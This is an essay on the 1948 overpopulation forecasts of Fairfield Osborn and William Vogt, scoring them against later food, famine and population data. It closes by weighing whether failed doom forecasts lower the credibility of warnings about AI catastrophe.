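# Osborn's Our Plundered Planet and Vogt's Road to Survival: two 1948 forecasts of collapse and their use in the AI debate

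## What did Osborn and Vogt predict in 1948, and who listened?

In 1948 two American books, Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet* and William Vogt's *Road to Survival*, argued that the human population was growing while the land that fed it deteriorated, and that famine and war would make civilisation collapse unless people changed course. Both became international bestsellers. The general collapse did not happen. People now cite forecasts of this kind as a reason to discount warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Whether that is a good reason depends partly on what Osborn and Vogt predicted, and their books are less definite about this than their reputation suggests.

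Osborn (1887–1969) came from a rich and well-connected family. His father was a prominent palaeontologist and a eugenicist, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Osborn studied biology, went into business, retired in 1935 and devoted the rest of his life to conservation, from 1940 as president of the New York Zoological Society. Vogt (1902–1968) was an ornithologist. From 1939 to 1941 he studied the seabirds of Peru's guano islands, where the birds' droppings were a valuable fertiliser. When the currents shifted and the anchovies vanished, millions of birds fled and left their chicks to die, as The Marginalian's *Road to Survival* (2021) recounts. McCormick's *Of Birds, Guano, and Man* (2005) traces Vogt's later programme to these years. Nobody could alter the biology, so conservation had to change human behaviour. Vogt then surveyed more than twenty countries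 for the Pan American Union, an association of American republics, and much of his book describes the eroded hillsides he saw there.

Desrochers and Hoffbauer's *The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb* (2009) is the fullest guide to both books. It quotes them at length and gives page numbers, but it is hostile to Osborn and Vogt, and other sources correct it on a few points.

### Malthus, deer and carrying capacity

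Both books start from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) gives a simplified version of his core argument. Population grows by multiplying (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), while food supplies grow only by adding (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). After four steps, population has grown sixteenfold and food only fivefold, so hunger, disease or war cuts the population back. Neo-Malthusians accept this argument and conclude that people must limit births.

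Malthus argued that the food supply grows too slowly. Osborn and Vogt made his argument more pessimistic by claiming that the land that produces the food is itself disappearing. Bonasera (2024) points out in *Freedom From What?* that Malthus had shown no open interest in environmental damage as such.

They also had the concept of carrying capacity, which Malthus lacked. It is the largest population that an area of land can support indefinitely. Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, traces the phrase to the shipping trade of the 1840s, where it meant the cargo a steamer could hold. By the 1880s writers on Australia and New Zealand were using it for the number of sheep a pasture could feed, and in the 1930s Aldo Leopold, who largely founded game management in the United States, applied it to deer and quail. One of his chief examples was the Kaibab plateau in Arizona,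 where the authorities banned hunting and exterminated the wolves. The deer multiplied, and in the mid-1920s the herd collapsed, though researchers still dispute the causes. Leopold concluded that managers should keep a herd below the number its range can feed.

Vogt, an admirer of Leopold, carried the lesson over to people with very little adjustment. He complained that a United Nations report on Greece contained no proposal to reduce Greek births, and remarked that such an omission would disqualify a wildlife manager (p. 206). He also offered a formula, which Sayre quotes with Vogt's definitions:

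C = B : E

C is carrying capacity, B is biotic potential, E is environmental resistance, and the colon marks a ratio. Ecologists had used "biotic potential" for the rate at which an animal could breed in ideal conditions. Vogt applied the term to land, and Time magazine, reviewing the book in November 1948, defined it as the production capacity of an acre. Environmental resistance is everything that keeps the land from reaching that capacity, such as drought, pests or worn-out soil. Irrigation lowers E and so raises C. If the formula is read as arithmetic, doubling E would halve the number of people an acre could support.

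Nobody could calculate anything with the equation, because Vogt had no way of measuring B or E separately. Sayre calls it a tautology because any shortfall from the theoretical ceiling counts as resistance, so no harvest could show the formula to be wrong. Sayre is right about the formula, but Vogt also claimed that the practical ceiling was "in most of the world dropping lower every year", which could be true or false.

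### The argument of the two books

The first premise is that land is finite. Vogt wrote that "the earth is not made of rubber" (p. 194), so each additional person leaves less land for everyone else. Kirkus Reviews (1948) reported an estimate of 2.6 billion acres of arable land, or little more than an acre for each person then alive.

Erosion then reduces the supply of productive land. When farmers clear a slope or let animals graze it bare, roots no longer hold the soil, and rain washes it into the rivers. The rivers flood more often, and the water table sinks. Osborn cited an estimate that the world had lost more productive soil in the last few decades than in all previous time (p. 69). Both men also used land damage to explain history. Vogt thought that goats and axes had done more harm to Babylonia than the armies of Cyrus (p. 19), and Osborn blamed the ruin of Spanish land on the Mesta,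 a medieval guild of sheepherders whose royal privileges let its flocks strip the commons (pp. 148–151).

Meanwhile, population grows at a rising rate. Time's *Too Many People*, a notice of Osborn's book, puts it at 400 million in 1630, twice that by 1830, 1.6 billion by 1900, and over two billion in 1948, with about 20 million more people each year. Vogt blamed medicine, sanitation and famine relief, which had lowered death rates while birth rates stayed the same.

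Osborn and Vogt argued that trade and invention could only postpone collapse, even if they had always provided more food in the past. Europe had fed itself from the Americas, Africa and Australia, wearing out their soils, and no new continents remained. Vogt called industrial methods a "stopgap" (pp. 77–78) and objected that tractors left no manure and ran on dwindling petroleum (p. 147). Osborn wrote that chemical fertiliser could never replace the natural processes that make soil fertile (p. 68).

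The case for collapse depends most on this last step. Erosion and population growth were both real, but the conclusion would not follow if yields per acre could rise faster than erosion removed farmland, or if birth rates fell on their own as countries grew richer. Neither book examines these possibilities nearly as carefully as it examines erosion.

Near the end of *Road to Survival*, Vogt asked readers to imagine a graph with two curves (p. 287). One shows human numbers, level for centuries and then climbing steeply over the previous fifty years. The other shows resources, meaning topsoil, forest, water and grassland, which were level apart from local dips until they began to plunge about a hundred and fifty years earlier. Vogt wrote that the curves had "long since crossed" and were drawing apart. The crossing is a figure of speech, since the graph has no common unit for people and topsoil.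 But if resources have fallen short and numbers are still rising, people must be living off capital, eating food grown on soil that will not be there for their grandchildren. Vogt compared this to living on promissory notes (p. 284). On this view a good harvest is no evidence against the forecast, because harvests can stay good until the soil runs out.

### What the books forecast

Osborn and Vogt both mixed predictions with warnings and value judgements, and they usually gave no dates. Desrochers and Hoffbauer give page numbers for the claims below. Time and The Marginalian quote the passages on China and on the curves more fully.

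| Claim | Where | Dated? | Hedged or flat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population will reach three billion | Osborn, p. 40 | Yes, but sources disagree on the date | Stated as an expectation |
| Conflicts driven by population pressure will "unquestionably" grow more violent, even to social disintegration | Osborn, p. 30 | No | Flat |
| A fall in living standards is "unavoidable" | Vogt, p. 80 | No | Flat |
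| China will suffer extensive famines | Vogt, p. 238 | "Within the next few years" | Nearly flat: "little hope" of escape |
| India will have over 432 million people | Vogt, pp. 226–227 | By 1950 | Flat, on State Department estimates |
| British withdrawal may reverse India's population growth | Vogt, p. 237 | No | Hedged: "may well" |
| The United States would be better off with 100 million people than with 150 million | Vogt, p. 147 | No | A judgement about welfare, not a forecast |
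| Population will go on rising and resources falling | Vogt, on the curves of p. 287 | "For some decades" | Flat |

Sources disagree about when Osborn expected the world's population to reach three billion. Desrochers and Hoffbauer put it at the middle of the twenty-first century, while the reviewer in Creem's *Books* (1969), the book page of a rock magazine, gives the end of the twentieth. Osborn's own figure of 20 million more people a year points to the late 1980s, which is closer to the earlier date, but he may have expected growth to slow. Many scientists did. Sayre quotes a leading ecology textbook of 1953 in which world population levels off at about 2.6 billion. By either account, Osborn underestimated growth, since the population passed three billion around 1960.

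In Vogt's remark about India, the reversal he thought likely, and welcomed, presumably meant more deaths. He had written that disease, famine and fighting once limited India's population, and that British rule removed those checks.

Only the claims about Chinese famine and India's 432 million had dates that came soon after publication. The gravest statements in both books are conditional. Vogt wrote that if people went on ignoring carrying capacity they could not long escape another great war, and he cited unnamed authorities who thought it would probably wipe out at least three-quarters of the human race (pp. 16–17). Osborn, as Bonasera quotes him, warned that after "another century like this" civilisation would face its final crisis. Taken literally, that deadline is 2048. Osborn and Vogt therefore did not predict the end of civilisation by any year that has now passed. They deserve no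 credit for leaving out such a date, because undated forecasts are easy to make and hard to prove wrong.

### Remedies, and where Osborn was milder

Osborn thought the damage to the land would eventually prove more deadly than the Second World War (p. vii) and that it threatened human survival (p. ix). He differed from Vogt in his tone and in what he wanted done. He allowed that technologists might "outdo themselves" in finding substitutes, though not by enough (p. 201), and he saw real progress in American conservation over the previous ten years (p. 196). His remedies were public education, cooperation between government and industry, and an overall plan for land use. *Osborn Publishes Our Plundered Planet* (Delaney, 2023) also lists better distribution and a curb on population growth. Osborn had little to offer on how to curb that growth, and Vogt, a friend, complained in print that the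 book kept returning to overpopulation without a workable way to stop it.

Vogt set two conditions for recovery (p. 265). People should take from forests, soils and fisheries only what those could replace, and they should reduce demand to match, by consuming less per head or by having fewer children. He thought that civilisation could not survive a drastic cut in consumption, so the remaining option was to have fewer children. He proposed adding freedom "from excessive numbers of children" to the four freedoms that President Roosevelt had proclaimed in 1941.

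Vogt wrote that the United States should not "subsidize the unchecked spawning" of countries such as India and China until they had adopted a rational population policy (p. 77). McCormick reports that Vogt would have withheld aid from Greece on the same terms. Vogt preferred that couples choose small families freely, and expected that most would with education, but McCormick says he was ready to accept coercion in some parts of the world.

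Desrochers and Hoffbauer say Vogt called a high death rate one of the greatest assets of poor economies in general (p. 186). Vogt's sentence, which SourceWatch's *William Vogt* reproduces, refers only to Chile, calling the rate "one of the greatest national assets of Chile, perhaps the greatest asset". But he expressed the same thought throughout the book. He saw no kindness in saving people from malaria so that they could starve more slowly (p. 13), and he attacked doctors for believing that they had a duty to keep as many people alive as possible (p. 48). He wrote that a lower death rate would be the greatest tragedy China could suffer, a line that Truthdig's *The Wizard and the Prophet* quotes. He also expected famines in China, and wrote that from the world's point of view they might be "not only desirable but indispensable". Time printed that passage in full, so later critics did not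 invent it.

### Readers and heirs

Both books quickly reached a large readership. *Road to Survival* came out in August 1948 as a Book of the Month Club selection. Osborn's publisher had reprinted *Our Plundered Planet* (1948) eight times by the end of the year, and it eventually appeared in thirteen languages. Albert Einstein commented that reading it made most political quarrels seem futile. In Britain, the philosopher C. E. M. Joad (1949), in *Man and his environment*, called it the best and clearest account of the human predicament he had read.

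Vogt arranged translations of *Road to Survival* into nine languages, and *Reader's Digest* carried a condensed version around the world. Desrochers and Hoffbauer count eleven languages for the condensation, while McCormick lists eight foreign editions. The sources disagree more about readership. Desrochers and Hoffbauer give an estimate of 20 to 30 million for the book, but McCormick traces that figure to Vogt, who was guessing at the audience for everything he had published, including magazine articles. The book's own readership was therefore smaller, by an unknown amount. By the estimate Desrochers and Hoffbauer cite, the book was still the biggest environmental bestseller before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1962.

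Some of the readers were influential. American colleges assigned Vogt's book as a text, and the International Union for the Protection of Nature, founded in 1948, put it on its recommended reading list. When *Congressional Digest* covered President Truman's plans for foreign aid, it used Vogt's views as the opposing case. Experts found little new in either book. The economist Erich Zimmermann, writing in 1951, thought the books' achievement was to bring together what specialists had been saying separately about soil, water and population, and to say it with an evangelist's fervour.

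Osborn helped to found the Conservation Foundation in 1948 to make ecological problems better known, and led it as president until 1961 and then as chairman. Concern with births had been a theme of Vogt's book, and from 1951 to 1962 he directed the Planned Parenthood Federation of America, the country's leading birth control organisation. He joined Osborn's foundation as its secretary in 1964.

Hugh Moore, a businessman who campaigned for population control, published a twenty-two-page pamphlet called *The Population Bomb!* in 1954. Desrochers and Hoffbauer name *Road to Survival* as its most important inspiration. By 1967 the pamphlet had gone through thirteen editions and nearly one and a half million copies. Its title came into common use, and the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich used it for a book in 1968.

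Paul Ehrlich traced his Malthusian views to a lecture by Vogt that he heard as a college student in the early 1950s, but he listed Osborn's book rather than Vogt's in the bibliography of *The Population Bomb*. Desrochers and Hoffbauer suspect he chose Osborn because Osborn showed less contempt for human life. In 1990 Paul and Anne Ehrlich defined overpopulation by carrying capacity, much as Vogt had, and concluded that nearly every nation had already passed the limit. By the late 1960s, though, fear of overpopulation was so widespread that Ehrlich could have picked it up almost anywhere, and Vogt's lecture doesn't explain why millions of Americans were ready to believe him. *The Population Bomb* had sold more than three million copies by 1990, and people now associate the forecast with Ehrlich and seldom with Vogt or Osborn.

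## How did the forecasts turn out, and why?

Vogt made one forecast about food that had a definite date and covered enough time to be a fair test. He wrote that it was "obvious" that in fifty years the world could not support three billion people at anything but "coolie standards", the living standard of a poor Asian labourer, for most of them. Enzler (1950) quotes the passage in *Can the World Feed Itself?*, a pamphlet for a Catholic association that opposed birth control. By 1998, when the fifty years ended, the world had about six billion people, and on average they ate considerably better than people had in 1948.

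The population has kept growing, and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts it at 8.3 billion in July 2026. *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. It also reports that life expectancy rose from 57 to 73 between 1968 and 2023, while the yearly death rate fell from 12 per thousand people to 8. According to the obituary, undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure is actually an estimate for the whole world by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), so the fall in developing countries was a little smaller, though still very large.

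Deaths from famine fell too, though not at once. Famines killed more than ten million people in the 1940s, and China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions more. The toll dropped to a few million in the 1970s and has mostly been lower since. These totals are rough because famine deaths are hard to separate from deaths in war and epidemics, but no plausible correction would remove the decline.

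| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Osborn: three billion people, in 2000 or 2050 | The world passed three billion around 1960 | Right direction, far too low |
| Vogt: over 432 million people in India by 1950 | About 437 million in 1951, within the borders before partition | Hit |
| Vogt: India's growth may reverse once the British leave | India alone now has more than 1.4 billion people | Miss, though hedged |
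| Vogt: extensive famines in China within a few years | The great famine began eleven years later | Miss on date and cause |
| Vogt: most of three billion people in poverty by 1998 | Six billion people, on average better fed | Miss |
| Vogt: living standards must fall | They rose in most of the world | Miss |
| Vogt: far fewer steaks within most Americans' lifetimes | Americans ate much more beef per head by the mid-1970s | Miss |
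| Vogt: numbers up and resources down for decades | Numbers rose and soil and forest shrank, but food supply grew | Partial hit |
| Both: careless use of DDT will kill birds, fish and useful insects | It did | Largely a hit |
| Osborn: population pressure will make conflicts more violent | Nobody agrees which wars population pressure caused | Too vague |
| Both: civilisation will collapse unless people change course | No date, and a condition attached | Too vague so far |

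The only clearly correct forecast was a short-range estimate of India's population that Vogt took from the State Department. It evidently covered the undivided country, so it should be compared with the combined 1951 counts of 361 million people in the new Republic of India and 76 million in Pakistan, not with the Republic's count alone. Forecasts about food that gave a date did badly. Time wrote in 1960 that events had proved the "plundered-planet school" wrong whenever it set a date for population to outrun food.

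The warnings of collapse are harder to refute, because they applied only if people failed to change course. Some countries adopted conservation and others did not, so a defender can always say the forecast was never tested.

Vogt was partly right about his two curves. Population kept rising, as he expected, and farmers kept losing soil. Desrochers and Hoffbauer quote an estimate by the Ehrlichs and a colleague that about 24 billion tons of topsoil were lost each year in the mid-1980s. But Vogt meant the second curve to represent people's means of survival, and the food supply grew faster than the population.

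### China and DDT

Floods and civil war brought hunger to parts of China in 1949 and 1950, soon after Vogt's warning, but the great famine came a decade later. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 40 million, which probably makes it the deadliest famine on record. An admirer of Vogt could argue that an error of a few years hardly matters given how many people died.

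The famine's causes were largely political, which weakens it as support for Vogt's forecast. In the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's government forced farmers into communes, moved labour from the fields into making steel, and requisitioned grain according to harvest reports that officials had inflated. It went on exporting grain while villagers starved. Bad weather contributed, and China was so close to subsistence that it had little margin for such mistakes, so crowding may have raised the death toll. Vogt did take politics into account, since he expected civil war to help bring on famine. But his larger claim was that China had too many people for its land, and if that were right, hunger should have worsened as the population grew. Enzler, summarising Vogt, puts China's population at almost half a billion and says that a quarter of its land had already lost all productive capacity. China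 now has 1.4 billion people, who are much better fed, and it has had no comparable famine since the Great Leap Forward.

Osborn and Vogt were ahead of their time on DDT. The chemist who discovered that it kills insects won a Nobel Prize in 1948, the year their books appeared. Osborn reported early experiments in which birds died after eating poisoned insects, and he also feared for fish, frogs and toads. Vogt objected to "widespread and unselective use" because DDT also killed pollinators and the insects that keep pests down. Later research confirmed most of this. The worst damage to birds of prey came when a breakdown product of DDT accumulated along the food chain and thinned their eggshells, which neither man seems to have foreseen. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon recovered.

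Vogt was right about the insects, but his objection to saving people from malaria fared worse. Malaria control went on to save millions of lives, and the mass starvation he expected to follow did not occur.

### An acre per person, then a third of an acre

Vogt's 2.6 billion acres of arable land had to feed about 2.5 billion people in 1950. The same land would have to feed about 8.3 billion now, more than three times as many.

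- 1950: 2.6 ÷ 2.5 = 1.04 acres per person
- 2026: 2.6 ÷ 8.3 = 0.31 acres per person
- Increase in yield needed on fixed land: 1.04 ÷ 0.31 = about 3.3 times

So yields had to more than triple just to keep food per person level. The acreage cancels out of the last line, so this result doesn't depend on Vogt's figure, which was probably too low. Enzler used three billion acres, and modern counts are higher. Vogt also cited nutritionists who thought an adequate diet took two and a half acres per person. By that standard, 2.6 billion acres could properly feed about one billion people, an eighth of today's population.

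The average cereal yield has roughly tripled since the FAO's series began in 1961, from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare to a little over 4. Cropland grew by only about a tenth over the same years. The grain harvest was therefore multiplied by about 3.4 while the population was multiplied by 2.7, which leaves roughly a quarter more grain per person. Vogt was nearly right that cropland could not expand, but wrong that yields could not rise.

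### Where the extra food came from

Much of the growth in food production came from fertiliser. Since 1913 factories had been able to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, so farmers no longer depended on manure or on guano like that of Vogt's Peruvian islands. Time's *More to Eat*, a mid-1950s article about an FAO report, notes that fertiliser use had almost doubled since 1939 and the number of tractors had tripled. Food per head outside the Communist countries was already 2 per cent above its pre-war level. According to the article, Osborn and Vogt had based their predictions on figures from 1938 to 1946, when world food production fell by 5 per cent while population rose by 10 per cent. If so, they mistook the effects of the war for a long-term trend.

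New crop varieties let farmers use much more fertiliser. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a programme to improve Mexico's crops in 1943, and Norman Borlaug, a plant scientist from Iowa, joined it in 1944. The two books came out about five years after the programme began, so they cannot have prompted it. Truthdig's review of a later book on Borlaug and Vogt mentions a different motive, the American fear that poverty would lead to communism. But alarm about population may well have helped raise money to spread the new seeds in the 1960s.

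Borlaug first bred wheat that resisted rust, a fungus that ruined harvests. Tall wheat also fell over when given plenty of nitrogen, because its heads grew too heavy, so farmers gained little from extra fertiliser. Borlaug crossed his wheats with a short Japanese type whose stiff stalks could carry the weight. Mexico's 1963 wheat crop was six times that of 1944, as Desrochers and Hoffbauer note, although Vogt had cited a report that the country had no more than a third of the land it needed for a reasonable diet. By the 1980s Mexico, Pakistan and India were growing enough wheat for themselves and in some years exporting it, according to the farming site AGDAILY, and other breeders had done the same for rice in Asia. Vogt once visited Borlaug's research station and was "aghast" to find someone trying to get more food out of soil he considered exhausted.

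Trade covered shortfalls in the meantime. When the monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966, India imported roughly a fifth of the United States wheat crop. Vogt thought such imports wore out the exporting country's soil, but American yields were rising so fast that the government was struggling with surpluses.

The forecasts were also wrong about births. In the demographic transition, better food and medicine first lower the death rate, and the population grows quickly because parents keep having as many children as before. Later, as people become richer and better educated, the birth rate falls and growth slows. ACOUP argues that Malthus mistook the first stage for a permanent law, and that every society that has gone through the transition so far has done so only once. Vogt made a similar mistake a century and a half later, even though Europe had largely completed the transition by then.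 According to Reason, more than half of all countries now have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population steady in the long run.

Charles Mann's book *The Wizard and the Prophet* (2018) presents Borlaug and Vogt as founders of two opposed ways of thinking. Mann's wizards expect science to get people past natural limits, while his prophets think the limits are real and people must live within them. The magazine Distillations traces Borlaug's optimism to his family's tractor, which let them grow crops to sell on the half of the farm they had used for animal feed. They spent the money on fertiliser and better seed, and in time the harvest quadrupled on the same land.

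Mann finds things to admire and dislike in both Vogt and Borlaug. He objects to Vogt's tracing almost every problem to population, and thinks Vogt bears some intellectual guilt for India's forced sterilisations in the 1970s and China's one-child policy. But he accepts much of what Vogt's followers say against the Green Revolution, including that it polluted, used enormous amounts of water, and made land so valuable that rich owners evicted their sharecroppers. He still agrees with Borlaug that the critics have never convincingly explained how else they would have fed everyone.

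Mann (2018) first sided with Vogt, switched to Borlaug's side when the predicted famines did not happen, and has lately begun to waver. In *Can Planet Earth Feed 10 Billion People*, he recalls realising on the night his daughter was born that almost 10 billion people would be alive when she reached his age, and wondering how that could work. He thinks the two sides disagree more about values than about facts. That may be true of how people ought to live, but whether yields could triple was a question of fact, and Borlaug's side had the better answer.

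### Could Osborn and Vogt have known?

Critics published much of the case against the forecasts within months. In November 1948, Time's *Eat Hearty* drew on government soil scientists who denied that soil has a fixed capacity. Farmers in New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio had used lime, fertiliser and clover to make thin forest soils more fertile than the pioneers had found them. India averaged ten bushels of wheat an acre and Denmark fifty, so poor countries could raise their yields a great deal with existing methods. People also did not breed until the food ran out, as fruit flies do in a bottle. Well-fed Sweden had 15 births a year per thousand people, while hungry Chile had 33.

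Enzler notes that American crop yields had barely risen in the seventy years before 1937, so someone of Vogt's generation could reasonably have grown up thinking of them as fixed. But by 1948, production per acre was 37 per cent above its average for the late 1930s. Vogt pointed to land in Ohio where erosion had cut the corn harvest from 100 bushels an acre to 42. Researchers in the same state treated land that had lost all its normal topsoil, and in the fifth year they harvested 86 bushels an acre.

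Desrochers and Hoffbauer also describe two books written partly in reply. In *New Worlds Emerging* (1949), the geographer Earl Parker Hanson argued that only an economy, not a piece of land, can be overpopulated, and that parents would want fewer children once they could worry about sending them to college. In *The Geography of Hunger* (1952), the Brazilian physician Josué de Castro blamed hunger on too few producers rather than too many eaters. His example was a group of Japanese immigrants who bought ruined coffee land near São Paulo for almost nothing and turned it into market gardens that helped feed the city.

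Experts in 1948 were split over the two books, so a general reader could not simply have followed expert opinion. Ecologists mostly praised the books and soil scientists mostly criticised them, though Enzler reports that Hugh Bennett, head of the US Soil Conservation Service, thought the country was already short of good land. But the question was how much an acre could grow, and most people who studied that professionally thought Vogt was wrong.

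The critics also made errors. Robert Salter, who ran agricultural research for the American government, based his plans on an FAO forecast of 2.25 billion people in 1960, which some experts thought too high. The actual population was about three billion. Salter expected much of the extra food to come from 1.3 billion acres of new farmland in the far north and the tropics, and Hanson had similar hopes for Alaska and the Amazon. Farmers opened up far less new land than Salter expected. Time called kudzu, a vine that southern farmers were planting to hold the soil, "miraculous", but it now smothers trees across the American South.

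So the critics were right about the outcome but had a poor idea of how it would come about. In 1948 an informed person could know that yields could rise and that birth rates fall as countries grow richer, but nobody could know that both would happen in Asia, or how soon. That uncertainty justified worry about famine, but not Vogt's claim that a fall in living standards was "unavoidable".

### Luck and borrowed time

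Some writers still defend the two books. The foreword to Linnér's *The Return of Malthus*, a history of the post-war fear of scarcity, suggests that the neo-Malthusians may have seen "a few realities that we are in danger of forgetting". When the New Statesman reprinted Joad's review in 2021, its introduction said that climate change had made humanity's predicament worse than the one Osborn described. Osborn deserves little credit for foreseeing this, since neither he nor Vogt gave much credence to the idea that people were changing the climate, as Desrochers and Hoffbauer note.

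One defence of the forecasts is that the world was lucky. If Borlaug had failed, or his wheat had reached India ten years later, the droughts of the 1960s might have killed many more people. Distillations repeats an estimate that his work prevented a billion deaths. Nobody can check that number, because it depends on what governments and farmers would have done without him, but a much smaller number would still support the defence.

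Luck explains India's narrow escape better than it explains why the forecasts failed overall. Food per head had passed its pre-war level by the mid-1950s, before the short wheat varieties had left Mexico. American corn, Asian rice, fertiliser factories and falling birth rates all helped, and none of them depended on Borlaug. Even the gap between Indian and Danish harvests was one that someone else could have closed. A good forecast can fail because of one unlikely event, but these failed for several reasons, most of them already visible in 1948.

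The other defence, which the Ehrlichs repeated in 1993, is Vogt's own argument that good harvests are using up the soil, so the damage has only been delayed. If erosion were outpacing improvements in farming, yields should by now be levelling off or falling. World yields are still rising, and estimates of the yield lost to erosion are usually a fraction of one per cent a year. Fertiliser can hide soil loss for a long time, though, so this evidence weakens the argument without disproving it.

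The task of feeding a growing population is also getting easier. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Feeding that many people at today's standard would take about 24 per cent more food, an increase of less than 0.4 per cent a year, compared with the 1.6 per cent a year that population growth has required since 1950. Richer diets would require a larger increase, and a hotter climate would make it harder to achieve.

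Vogt's argument holds best for water. Kirkus Reviews, summarising Mann's book, notes that farming uses three-quarters of the world's accessible fresh water and that shortages are already alarming. Farmers in the Indian Punjab and parts of the American High Plains pump groundwater much faster than rain replaces it, so their harvests depend on a shrinking supply. When the wells fail, they will have to grow less or find water elsewhere.

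## Does a record of failed doom forecasts make an AI catastrophe less likely?

Most of the food forecasts of 1948 failed, and so did Ehrlich's more specific ones from 1968. Writers who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe list these failures with others and argue that warnings about AI belong on the same list.

McKenzie (2023), in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, draws the comparison most directly. The essay, published in the newsletter Pessimists Archive, opens with Ehrlich's line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." McKenzie says a reader in 2023 could easily take this for the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had just written in Time that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He concludes that history will prove Yudkowsky as wrong as Ehrlich. He also raises technical objections that do not depend on Ehrlich's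 record. For instance, he argues that chess, where computers have long beaten people, is unlike the world because it is a bounded game that a program can practise against itself millions of times.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". He lists the population bomb, peak oil, the zombie apocalypse and a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. He thinks nuclear war was the only real technological danger. He assumes the warnings about AI are wrong, so he does not examine the case for worrying about it.

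His list is careless in places. It includes zombies, which no expert forecast. He also counts a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a failure, because Covid-19 killed seven million. But that figure covers only the deaths governments confirmed. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and other estimates run higher, so the pundit was roughly right.

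*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, a September 2026 editorial in Issues & Insights, quotes three predictions. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Greta Thunberg warned in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. Ehrlich predicted in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the next ten years. The editors say they would worry about AI if they had not heard so many similar predictions. Ehrlich's forecast failed. Thunberg's gave a deadline for ending fossil fuel use but no date for extinction, so it is too early to judge.

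In *The Doom Franchise*, published in November 2026, the computer scientist Ben Recht uses the same history differently. Recht (2026) argues that *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report built on computer simulations, made Ehrlich's rough sums seem scientifically rigorous, and that AI forecasters do the same when they extend exponential curves. His main complaint is that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, an influential account of how AI might take over, are "design documents, not forecasts", because they repeat what engineers and executives say they want to build. Ehrlich forecast famines that nobody was trying to cause, whereas companies are spending trillions of dollars on AI. If Recht is right, the forecasts about AI are more likely to come true than Ehrlich's were, at least where they concern what companies will build.

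Ben Landau-Taylor is the most careful of these writers. His essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) starts after the First World War, when politicians and intellectuals became convinced that new weapons would destroy civilisation. Fears of nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming followed. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would be fatal if it went far enough. Some then sketch how it could happen within a decade or two, and journalists and activists repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He accepts that each forecast needs its own evaluation and uses the record only as a reason to insist on a complete argument.

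On population, all five writers refer to Ehrlich or the title of his book, not to Osborn or Vogt. Aleteia (2017), a Catholic news site, names both 1948 books in a survey of failed predictions, but as forerunners of Ehrlich. The two books therefore enter the AI debate through Ehrlich, who learned his Malthusianism partly from Vogt. Charles Mann's labels, "wizards" and "prophets", are used more widely than Vogt's name. Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, used them in a draft essay, *Wizards and prophets of AI*, to distinguish prophets, who want to slow AI down, from wizards, who don't. Crawford leans towards the wizards, but he writes that the past errors of doomsayers do not show that the warning about AI is wrong.

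### The argument as a base rate

A list of failed forecasts supports an argument when it gives a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Since the First World War, sincere people with good credentials have repeatedly warned that civilisation was close to collapse. When they gave dates, they were nearly always wrong. Someone who knew nothing else about a new warning of this kind should expect it to be wrong too. The people who warn about AI are also sincere and well qualified, so their warning should start with a low probability, which only evidence about AI itself should raise.

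How low depends on the count. Suppose, purely for illustration, that fifty such warnings have come due and none has come true. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) = 1.9%

The rule avoids treating zero out of fifty as a probability of zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical essay, points out that human extinction has a base rate of zero but concedes that this is only a mild comfort. It gives a better reason for doubt by citing Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and found that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field. If AI researchers do the same, their credentials should carry less weight than they usually do.

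It is not obvious which warnings belong in a record of failed forecasts. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls a paper in the journal Science by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues. They thought that food would keep up with population, which would accelerate towards infinity until people were "squeezed to death". The day has now passed without incident. But 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and in 2026 it fell on a Friday, so he may not have been entirely serious. The failure of his forecast is therefore weak evidence against other warnings.

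### False alarms and missed dangers

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the claim that warnings nearly always fail. He was replying to someone who argued that people once feared coffee, coffee proved safe, and AI would therefore prove safe too. Alexander objects that people who list failed warnings go looking for false alarms and leave out dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco and lead in petrol, which killed or poisoned enormous numbers. A sceptic would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has. He would give a little weight to an unbiased survey of past fears, and almost none to a collection made to prove a point.

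This is a good answer to Lewis, who groups together warnings about harms of every size. It is a weaker answer to the base rate for civilisational collapse, since neither tobacco nor leaded petrol threatened civilisation. Both cases show that a lack of alarm doesn't prove safety, but that is no evidence that warnings of collapse are reliable.

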